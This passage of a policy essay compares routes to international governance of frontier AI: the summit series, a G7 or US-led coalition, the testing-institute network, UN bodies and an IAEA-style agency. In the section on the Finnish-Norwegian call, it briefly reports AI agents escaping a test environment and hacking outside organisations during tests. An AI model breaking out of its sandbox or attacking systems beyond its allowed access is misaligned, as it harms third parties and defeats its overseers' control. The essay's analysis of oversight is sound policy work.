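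Safety may also be a problem of trust rather than temptation. Suppose two states both believe an untested model could cause a disaster at home. If both wait for the tests, each gets 5, while a state that releases early against a rival that waits gets only 3. As before, each gets 1 if both release early, and a state that waits while its rival releases gets 0. Each state now prefers to wait if the other does, even if they will never meet again, so how much they value future payoffs no longer matters. Waiting is the better choice for a state that thinks the chance of its rival waiting is more than one in three.

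In such a case, governments need evidence about each other more than they need threats. One meeting that set up credible inspections could do more than ten annual summits without them. Regular meetings still help because each government can watch how the others behave over time, but it will also see their failures.

The series has so far produced little evidence of this kind. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify many of the safety claims that regulators now require. It also describes a broader retreat, visible in the summits' changing themes, the renaming of Britain's AI safety institute and the replacement of the American one with a new centre. These changes had separate causes, but all moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. Less checking is harmful whichever kind of problem governments face, because cheats stay hidden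 for longer and honest governments have less reason to trust each other.

### A plan written a week before Paris

On 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published their plan for making the improvised summit series last. They considered the first two summits successful. In their view, the summits had addressed a subject that no other forum focused on, taken place regularly without any formal structure, and pushed governments and companies to act. They also credited the meetings with strengthening safety teams inside AI companies, although they gave no example.

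Several of the memo's authors were assessing their own work. Henry de Zoete had advised the British prime minister on AI, led the government's work on Bletchley and helped negotiate the Seoul texts. Yoshua Bengio leads the scientific report that the memo lists among the summits' achievements. Organisers of earlier summits also attended the workshop behind the memo. They know how the meetings worked, but they are not neutral judges of whether companies and governments would have acted without the summits.

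They were more cautious about the future. They wrote that the early hosts understood advanced AI and could organise a complicated event quickly, but that later hosts might not have the same expertise. They also expected attention to drift as other forums took up AI. Their recommendations are meant to make the series less dependent on whoever is hosting.

| Question | Recommendation | Trade-off | What has happened since |
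|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | A core group on advanced AI and a wider group on public benefits | Firm results or broad legitimacy | One main declaration for everyone in Paris and in New Delhi |
| Who hosts? | Core members bid and vote two years ahead, with regions taking turns | A well-prepared host or equal turns | Informal deals between interested governments |
| Who sets the agenda? | Three successive hosts share a plan, and the core group steers work on advanced AI | Continuity or the host's freedom | Each host has chosen its own theme |
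| Who does the office work? | A small team that stays on, plus the host's staff | Institutional memory or low cost and flexibility | Each host has relied mainly on its own officials |
| How often do they meet? | Every year, with a technical meeting of the core group in between | Speed or time to prepare | Intervals of 12 and then 16 months |
| How does the series relate to other bodies? | Regular contact with the UN and the network of safety institutes | Wider support or a separate identity | Geneva is to run back to back with a UN technology summit |

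### Two tracks

The two-track proposal matters most for safety. Track 1 would cover advanced AI. Its members would be countries that build it, have jurisdiction over the companies that do, or have relevant experts or regulations. Velasco and colleagues suggested sixteen possible members, including the United States, China, the EU, Britain, France, India and the United Arab Emirates. The leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover how AI can serve the public. Governments would concentrate their political declarations on Track 1.

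This arrangement would let a host pursue its own interests without pushing safety off the programme. A small group can reach decisions more easily, but including more countries protects the series from the charge that a few rich ones are deciding for everybody. The authors had already seen the French plans, which covered work, culture and other subjects, and warned that such a wide scope could draw the series into broader arguments about technology.

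The Paris summit largely confirmed the warning. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, described it as a turn to "boosterism" that failed to take the dangers of more powerful AI seriously. The New Delhi summit then showed what a broad track could achieve. The Global Network Initiative, a group of companies and civil society organisations that works on human rights in technology, brought nearly 50 academics and campaigners from the Global Majority (roughly, Africa, Asia and Latin America) to the city. According to its *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026), its events there drew more than 400 people. But the summit's main declaration had to suit everyone, and it left out frontier risk.

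A separate track would probably have kept the subject on the agenda in both cities, but it is less clear that it would have produced an agreement. The proposed core members include the governments that disagreed in Paris, and the memo does not explain how they would overcome a veto. Ministers went furthest on thresholds in Seoul, and they did so without China. If Track 1 worked by consensus, a reluctant power could block a text there as easily as it can refuse to endorse a declaration at a larger meeting.

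Leaders and companies returned to frontier safety outside the AI summits, at a remote meeting that President Macron called on 9 November 2026. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell’AI* (2026), citing the French presidency, reported that they supported independent evaluations for misuse and loss of control, better incident reporting, and ways to shut models down. The presidency specified no timetable or penalties. Burnham wants to take the subject to the G20 when Britain holds its presidency in 2027.

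The Paris call brings governments and companies together on frontier risk, much as Track 1 would have, which suggests demand for such a group. It also weakens the claim that the AI summits fill a gap no other forum can. That claim was stronger in early 2025. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the G7 had AI executives at the leaders' table in mid-2026, and within about six weeks the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance while China prepared two meetings of its own. The case for keeping the series now depends on showing that it does something better than its rivals, and New Delhi's silence on frontier risk makes this harder.

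### Hosts and their agendas

Velasco and colleagues considered four ways to choose hosts: a fixed rotation like the G7's, competitive bids, turns for each region, and joint hosting like Britain and South Korea's. A fixed rotation is predictable but may select a country that isn't ready. Bidding finds willing hosts but favours rich ones. As a compromise, they proposed that regions take turns, with Track 1 countries in the chosen region competing to host and all Track 1 members voting two years ahead.

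Governments have only partly adopted longer notice for hosts. The announcement in New Delhi, reported in Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), gave Switzerland sixteen months' notice and the Emirates about two years'. Japan has also expressed interest in hosting a later summit. There was no vote, and the past hosts and the next two are all in Europe or Asia.

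The Swiss case also exposes a weakness in the plan, which calls for neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend but restricts hosting to Track 1 countries. Switzerland is not among the sixteen countries suggested for that track, so the rule, applied strictly, could have excluded one of the most obvious neutral hosts. The plan also calls for membership to change over time, so the problem could be solved, but it would be better to treat hosting and technical capability as separate qualifications.

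A troika of hosts would keep subjects on the agenda from one summit to the next. The proposal goes further than the G20's troika and follows the Council of the EU, where three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme. The hosts would share a plan, but each would keep final authority over what its own summit produced.

That last condition limits what a troika could have done for safety, because a troika preserves whatever priorities its three hosts share, even if the shared priority is growth. If South Korea, France and India had drawn up a joint programme for 2025, it might well still have moved away from frontier risk, though in a more orderly way, since two of the three wanted to talk mainly about investment, adoption and access.

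Switzerland has so far chosen its summit's focus itself, while consulting widely. Thomas Schneider, a senior official at its Federal Office of Communications, said in New Delhi the day after the announcement that the Swiss had not yet decided on a focus and would work it out with others, building on all four earlier summits (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Over the following months, they settled on prosperity and responsible use. Safety returned to the programme because this host wanted it there, whereas the authors hoped the series could stop relying on the host's preferences.

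### Staff, meetings and follow-up

Much of the plan's practical value would come from a small permanent team. Velasco and colleagues rejected a full secretariat for now because it would need money and long negotiations, and because governments might distrust the organisation that housed it. China, for instance, does not belong to the OECD. They also rejected leaving everything to the host, since records and contacts would disappear at each handover. As a compromise, they proposed a core team that would stay on for several summits, while each host added its own staff and kept much of its freedom.

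The summits themselves have no such team, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has something close to one. Its secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute, so the work can continue when the summit moves. The British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in the report's foreword that the New Delhi summit would showcase it. A small office can therefore outlast a change of summit theme, though this one depends on one government's willingness to house it.

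The authors also proposed that ministers and experts from the core group meet between the annual summits to follow up on promises and discuss new research. In the example of the two states, a check halfway through the cycle shortens how long a breach can go unnoticed. Such a check would matter more now than when they wrote, because the summits are further apart.

The meetings leading up to Geneva are more open and less focused. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one officially approved event, a one-day conference near Lausanne in November on how Switzerland can avoid depending on American and Chinese AI. Such events widen the discussion, but they don't require governments to account for what they promised in Seoul.

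People outside government have asked for more structure. In May 2026, more than 65 people from five regions discussed what the Geneva summit should do at an online workshop that the Swiss communications office helped to host. According to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), they wanted a public register of commitments, each with a named owner and a deadline, along with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The North American group thought a simple tracker might be a more realistic start. A register would be inexpensive and would make it obvious when a host had dropped a subject. It would not uncover a secret training run; governments would need inspectors or technical means of detection for that.

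The recommendation to work with other bodies has fared best. The Geneva summit will take place back to back with AI for Good, an annual meeting run by the UN's telecommunications agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss have also said that they don't want to duplicate the UN's Global Dialogue, which will hold its next session in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit (United Nations, 2026). The Dialogue already has a joint secretariat drawn from four UN offices and agencies, and it will have more staff than the summit series.

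### Whether structure can make up for political will

Velasco and colleagues expected governments to start setting up a secretariat within six months and to agree on participation and handover procedures within a year. When Velasco and colleagues published an update in July 2026, almost a year and a half later, the series still had informal rules, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. They thought this limited its long-term effect on policy, and repeated their call for two tracks, along with a more durable secretariat, shared agendas and technical meetings.

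The lack of progress may show that the plan is as necessary as ever, because the series drifted as the plan's proponents had feared. It may also show that governments do not want the constraint. The first memo acknowledged that sustained political will would matter more than any particular design, and a government that dislikes shared rules on frontier AI has little reason to help build an office that would keep proposing them.

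Structure is most useful between these two cases, when governments care about safety but are distracted for a year or two. A small team can then keep the records and prepare technical proposals for a more interested host. Such a team could have continued the work on severe-risk thresholds through 2025 and 2026 even if the leaders in Paris and New Delhi didn't mention it, though it could not have made the United States accept the thresholds.

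Switzerland could try this on a small scale. Its Federal Office of Communications told the May workshop that it was considering how to give the series a more permanent form, and members of parliament from every party group have asked in a motion for a more ambitious summit and the funding for it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who supports the motion, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government has recommended accepting it. He wants countries to meet regularly in Geneva to negotiate common rules for the riskiest AI, as they have done in Basel for large banks. A less ambitious first step would be to keep some of the Swiss team in place after June 2027 and make them available to the Emirates.

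## The case for a smaller group of capable states

Velasco and colleagues would keep a core group on advanced AI inside a much larger summit. It would be simpler to form the core group separately and leave other subjects to the large summit. Few countries have much direct control over frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the United States and China as the world's only two major AI powers. Britain, France, Canada, Japan and a few others have smaller AI companies or supply the chip industry. Rules that all these countries accepted would cover nearly every frontier model. Most of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have no frontier developer to regulate.

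### Breadth and depth

In a 1996 article on treaty compliance, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. By that measure, a text that "takes note" of voluntary initiatives is very shallow, even if ninety governments endorse it.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three researchers modelled states that want different amounts of cooperation. If all the states found an organisation together, the reluctant ones keep cooperation low from the start. If the keenest states start alone and admit others only once they are willing to accept the existing rules, the organisation can grow with much less loss of cooperation. The order in which states join can therefore matter as much as how many eventually join.

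David Victor, a political scientist who works on climate policy, made a related argument in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). He wanted the dozen or so large emitters that produce most of the world's emissions to negotiate among themselves first. In a small group, a government can make a detailed offer that depends on what the others offer, which is nearly impossible among 190 governments. Members can also keep some of the benefits to themselves, which gives outsiders a reason to join. His model was world trade, where 23 countries concluded the original tariff agreement in 1947 and most others joined later.

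To illustrate the trade-off, suppose six states that together build 20 frontier models a year negotiate how many weeks outside testers get with each model before its release. State A would accept up to 12 weeks, B 10, C 8, D 4, E 3 and F only 1. A builds one of the models, B two, C nine, D seven, E one and F none. Because the states decide by consensus, adding a member can shorten the agreed testing period or leave it unchanged, but cannot lengthen it.

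| Members | Weeks of testing all will accept | Models the rule reaches | Total weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| A, B | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| A, B, C | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| All six | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The group of A, B and C gets the most total weeks of testing. Admitting D halves the testing period for everyone, and admitting F cuts it from three weeks to one without adding any models.

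But total weeks of testing is a crude measure, because testers probably find many of the worst faults early. Suppose every model has one dangerous fault, and eight weeks of testing catches 80% of these faults while four weeks catches 60%. The group of three would then catch 9.6 of the 20 faults a year, and the group with D would catch 11.4. D belongs in the group after all, because its seven models would otherwise go untested and an accident with one of them might harm other countries. F still adds nothing. The example supports a group of the states that build the technology, including the difficult ones.

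A, B and C might also get D to accept eight weeks. If they control something D needs, such as chips or customers, they can reserve it for states that follow the eight-week rule, and D may decide to follow the rule to get it. Victor's exclusive benefits are supposed to work this way.

D could be the United States as easily as China, since the United States refused to sign the Paris statement and declined to back the International AI Safety Report. A small group built around a reluctant leading state can cooperate only as deeply as that state will accept.

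### The lunch at Évian

The most prominent proposal for such a group came from two AI companies. On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Axios' *New global order* (2026) described the executives as sitting among the leaders as peers, which fairly reflects who holds the technical knowledge. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had taken both offline worldwide to comply.

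At the lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. One of them said Amodei wanted members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, a trade in chips and components that excludes China, and the dangers of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

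Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. This claim also rests on anonymous accounts of a private conversation, from one of CNBC's first two sources and a third person. Anthropic declined to comment, and neither Google DeepMind nor Carney's office responded immediately. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* relayed the same CNBC report, so it is not independent confirmation. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reported that Carney spoke publicly that day about relying less on a small number of AI providers and said it would be a mistake not to learn from the recent disruptions in access. He may have seen a coalition as a way to secure Canada's access.

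Sam Altman asked on the record for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. The word "globally" suggests a wider membership than a group of allies. But he also told the leaders that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", according to a Reuters report in Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, and it is not obvious how China would fit into that. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said openly that leaders from other countries had acknowledged that the United States could lead in setting standards. This makes the report about Carney more plausible, although Lehane represents a company with an interest in the outcome.

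Nobody made a binding commitment. Macron said that the G7 would create a platform for a few democracies to define standards and that ministers would meet in September to shape it, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The digital ministers met online on 20 October. The meeting produced a chair's statement that covered loss of control as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). The ministers agreed that their countries needed to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents. They also discussed a dedicated high-level group but did not decide to create one. They considered it partly because the G7 already handles the subject through four separate channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs.

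Four months after the Évian summit, seven allies and the EU had not yet decided whether to have a committee. A small group has fewer members who can veto a proposal, but they still have to agree on what they want.

Macron's remote meeting on 9 November went a little further. Participants committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, though they have not yet written it, and named the Évian talks among the work they were building on. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text of the commitment.

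### A network for testing

The international network of AI safety institutes already does some of what Altman asked for, with a modest budget and little publicity. In Seoul in May 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU agreed to form it. Kenya, the only African participant, also agreed to join, but China's counterpart is not a member.

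The institutes vary widely in resources and legal powers. Singapore gives its institute about S$10 million a year, Canada has set aside C$50 million over five years, and Japan's has around 23 staff. Most can test a model only if its developer cooperates. The EU's AI Office is an exception, since it can demand information from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

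In July 2025 the members ran a joint exercise on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They tested whether agents would leak sensitive information and what agents could do in cyberattacks. The main purpose was to learn how to test agents properly. One lesson was that practical choices, such as how long an agent may run or how many attempts it gets, can change the result, so two institutes could reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. Resolving such differences requires specialists to run the same test and compare results, which could not have been done through a declaration by ninety governments or a meeting of seven leaders.

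In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's AI Security Institute became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", as do the names of the British and American institutes. The work continued, and in October 2026 the G7 ministers' statement listed the network among the existing bodies whose work governments should use. The network is good evidence that a small technical group can develop a common standard. It is weaker evidence on whether such a group can hold members to limits they would gain by breaking, because the institutes have never tried to impose any on each other.

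### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the clearest case of a small group led by the United States. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The group focuses on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, although the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* also recognises that trustworthy AI systems matter for the signatories' security.

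The group combines one common declaration with separate agreements between Washington and each partner, a design that ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* compares to a hub and spokes. This avoids much of the problem in the example above, because Japan and Qatar do not have to agree with each other. Japan's agreement can be demanding even if Qatar would never accept the same terms. The drawback is that nearly everything has to go through Washington.

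On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were the seven already mentioned, plus India and Britain, according to the full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration covers critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy supplies and communications networks, and sensitive technology, meaning the goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give a hostile state a military advantage or economic leverage. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed so far would deal with innovation policy, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and "SI security and resilience" (SI is the American government's term for AI).

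The declaration is about protecting AI technology from outsiders. It does not address model safety in the sense that ministers meant in Seoul, which concerns harm from the technology itself. The signatories set no rules for testing a model before release, no threshold for severe risk and no procedure for a model that escapes its developer's control, though the security working group might take up such questions.

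Pax Silica could still matter for safety because its members control things that AI developers elsewhere need. In the six-state example, A, B and C could offer D access to such things. A government that wanted chips or investment from the group might accept outside testing in exchange. The members have not made that offer, and so far they have used their position for economic security. The common text is also not very deep by the measure of Downs and his co-authors, since it consists mostly of shared definitions and plans for further meetings. Any deeper commitments are more likely to be in the bilateral agreements.

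### Leaving China out

The obvious weakness of a coalition of American allies is that it excludes China, which builds some of the most capable models. Victor wanted to start with the countries that mattered most, whether or not they were friends, so a climate club without the largest emitter would have made little sense to him. An AI coalition without China makes just as little sense if the danger is an accident or a weapon that crosses borders.

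Supporters of a coalition can reply that allies share intelligence and test results they would not show China, and that they can agree on a position before approaching it. The United States and China also talk directly, so leaving China out of one group does not end all contact. This reply is reasonable if the group's aim is safety, but at Évian the aim was partly competitive. Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British company Synthesia, told POLITICO after the lunch how important it was "that we win in the AI race". Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said at the Hudson Institute that American-led systems should become the global default. Governments that join a coalition to stay ahead of China will find it awkward to ask each other to delay a powerful model for more testing, especially if China has not agreed to do the same.

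Excluded countries can also organise forums of their own. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Brookings cited alongside the Évian talks as a sign of the split. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA (2026). The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country. However, the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as competing with China on AI supply chains, and Beijing has good reason to read it that way.

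China proposed the rival forum in July 2025, before Pax Silica existed and almost a year before Évian, so it would be too simple to blame either group for it. Countries can also belong to more than one camp. The Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration and can invite China to the AI summit they will host in 2028. A coalition could reduce the risk of two separate systems by publishing its entry conditions and admitting any state that met them, which is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend. A safety coalition would have to base those conditions on testing and openness to inspection, and could not require loyalty to Washington.

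### Depending on Washington

Allied governments that joined such a group would also risk losing access to American models at short notice. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 cut them off from two leading models within a day, for reasons that Anthropic thought did not justify the step. Macron welcomed the fact that American officials took the danger seriously, but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if the United States could switch it off at any moment.

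The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to the restricted models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences. That would help the partners, but Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that it would also sort allies into tiers, with the United States deciding each ally's tier. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, had a similar worry about standards. He told POLITICO that owning and enforcing them was a way to become "unassailable" in other countries. Mensch has an interest in the matter because he competes with the American companies, but so do Amodei and Altman, whose firms would find it easiest to comply with rules based on their own practice.

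Defenders of American leadership could say that the allies depend on American models anyway, and that a coalition would at least give them a regular chance to object. The United States also depends on Japanese, Korean and other suppliers, and Mensch told the leaders that keeping this interdependence would be a source of stability. Its need for these suppliers gives the allies some leverage if they act together, which is harder when each has its own agreement with Washington. France is meanwhile putting more money into its own AI industry, which Macron presented as an insurance policy.

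The testing network offers an easier way to protect against an American withdrawal. Since 2025 the American government has renamed its institute twice and changed its mission once, telling it to guard against what the government considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But the network's coordinator is in London, and the other members have their own staff and test methods, so they could keep testing the models they have access to if the United States left.

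## The case for a body under the United Nations

In the six-state example, state F built no models, and admitting it only shortened the testing period for everyone else. But a model that escapes its developer's control in state C could break into F's hospitals and banks too, and F will have had no say in how carefully anyone tested it. Supporters of a UN body think that countries without frontier companies should help write the rules because they share the danger, and nearly all of these countries already have a seat at the United Nations.

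Supporters also argue that a summit series has no legal existence, so it cannot employ inspectors, hold confidential test results or sign an agreement on access to a data centre. An organisation that governments set up by treaty can do all three. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an independent body in Vienna that reports to the UN. Its inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and their work does not depend on who hosts a summit that year.

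Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argued for a UN-centred system in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. They wrote that no country can contain AI's risks through its own regulation and that none can escape them. They also pointed to a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from an OECD monitor of news reports, so part of the rise probably reflects greater press interest.

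### Trade fairs and company heads

Critics complain that hosts run the AI summits as trade fairs, and the investment announcements in Paris and the exhibition in New Delhi fit that description. A government courting AI companies has a reason to avoid asking which of their products are too dangerous to release. The complaint applies much less to Bletchley Park, because Britain kept that meeting small and focused on risk.

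Critics also object that company heads get the standing of governments, while campaigners and trade unions are limited to side events. The Paris Call, which came out of President Macron's remote meeting on 9 November, gives them some support. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed it, though early reports counted seven companies. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore promised independent testing on the same terms as governments that might one day have to enforce it. The four civil society signatories, which include Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, all work on research or policy, and none represents workers or consumers. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak.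 The signatories set no shared limits on risk.

Moving the talks to the UN would only partly reduce companies' influence. Company heads spoke there too, at a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, where they asked governments to regulate the technology their companies were building. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Companies will have influence wherever governments discuss AI, because they know the most about it, but only states can vote at the UN.

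### The September call

Two days before that meeting, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at UN headquarters in New York. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. That summer, Anthropic and Meta had also reported that their models broke into other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

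The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which contains three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has the expertise to evaluate models.
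- UN members should build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand depends on governments more than its wording suggests, because a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. The third demand commits nobody to more than exploring. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the leaders did not create an agency or specify any thresholds. The new institution would therefore still need the threshold work that the summits dropped after Seoul.

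Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed the call at its launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Switzerland and South Korea did not sign. The United Arab Emirates is the only past or future host of an AI summit that did. None of the 20 signatories is home to one of the most advanced AI companies. The call is good evidence that countries without such companies want a say, but it is little evidence of whether the countries that have them would accept a UN body.

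The organisers kept the list open to other leaders. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence in its headline. France moved closer to the group seven weeks later, when it hosted the Paris Call, which names the September call among the efforts it builds on. The other five governments that signed in Paris had all endorsed the September text.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call on the day of its launch and repeated its request that members explore an institution (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). Five days earlier, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). His support helps keep the idea under discussion, but only the member states can create and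 fund the body. The Future of Life Institute welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

### What the UN already has

The General Assembly created the two main "existing mechanisms" in 2025 through a single resolution, reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

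The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence. Its 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The Panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks of losing human control, on the day of the September call. Its work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, but the Panel has the advantage of a mandate from the General Assembly, so a government that dislikes its findings cannot dismiss it as another country's project. The experts have no power to demand access to a model, however, so Guterres had to invite frontier companies and AI safety institutes to help them.

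The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, gave governments without frontier companies a regular place to be heard. It did not produce an institution that could set or enforce standards, and the leaders in New York were still asking for one a little over two months later. The General Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue to promote sustainable development and narrow the digital divide between countries. A government that wants to discuss access to AI has at least as good a claim to the Dialogue's time as one that wants to discuss loss of control, so the Dialogue's focus could shift away from safety, much as the summits' did.

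China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Mills reported that it launched with 29 signatory countries in July 2026, a year after China proposed it and in the same month as the first Dialogue. China has presented it mainly as a way to share technology and skills with developing countries, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe the proposal as a Chinese contribution to global governance. A country could gain a lot from joining without promising anything about testing. For the organisation to matter much for safety, China would have to let other members examine its frontier models, and countries aligned with the United States would have to trust the results.

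### A nuclear-style agency for AI

None of these bodies has inspectors. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) set out how governments might move from the AI summits to a body with inspectors. He proposed two linked institutions.

The first, an International AI Agency, would write safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether states and companies followed them, and help countries gain access to the technology. The last task matters politically. The IAEA guards against the misuse of nuclear energy but also promotes its peaceful use, which gives countries without a nuclear industry a reason to accept inspections. By Belfield's count, 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the IAEA.

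The second is a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states may export nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the new agency's standards. Because chips go out of date within months or a few years, a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

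Such an agreement would add a penalty, which a summit declaration lacks. In the earlier two-state example, honesty was the better choice only if d, the weight a government puts on next year's payoff, was at least 0.5. Suppose that losing access to chips reduced a cheating state's yearly payoff after discovery from 1 to 0. The condition would become d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4, so somewhat less patient governments would also keep to the limit.

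#### What the summits would do

Belfield did not want the agency to replace the summits. In his plan, the AI safety institutes first test new models. They then compare methods through their network, and specialists might agree, for instance, on how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Governments adopt the result at an AI summit as a shared safeguard and then write it into their own laws. The agency begins to monitor compliance only after that, first by checking documents and later by auditing data centres.

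He gave the summits this role because they bring evidence to many governments at once, give leaders an occasion to announce new policies, and let companies and governments make agreements together. He compared the Seoul promise on thresholds to the IAEA's first safeguards, which covered only research reactors and small power reactors before governments gradually extended them. He also wanted a permanent summit secretariat to follow up on unfinished work and check on the companies' promises.

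The technical half of the plan has gone ahead since September 2024, with the institutes carrying out joint tests, but the political half stalled after the Seoul summit. The Geneva summit or the UN Dialogue could take up thresholds again. But inspectors will have nothing to check unless some group of ministers agrees on the safeguards.

#### Whose agency it would be

Belfield thought China's participation would be valuable but unlikely, given its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip export controls and American fears of espionage. He expected an agency of American allies instead. This small coalition would have inspectors but would not give most UN members the say that supporters of a UN body want for them.

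The chip agreement makes the difficulty worse. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. So the agency would rely for enforcement on a penalty that Chinese participants in the debate already reject. Belfield answered that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the existing controls did not. But China would still have to open its data centres to inspectors from an agency run by American allies, and it is hard to see why it would agree. Belfield also expected resentment from countries such as the Emirates, which buy many chips but had no strict frontier regulation in 2024.

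A less intrusive design might attract more members. Belfield discusses a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries' regulation, as international bodies do for aviation and shipping, instead of monitoring individual companies and sites. It would need fewer inspectors and have access to fewer secrets, but it would have to trust national regulators to oversee companies that their governments want to succeed.

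### Whether inspectors could check anything

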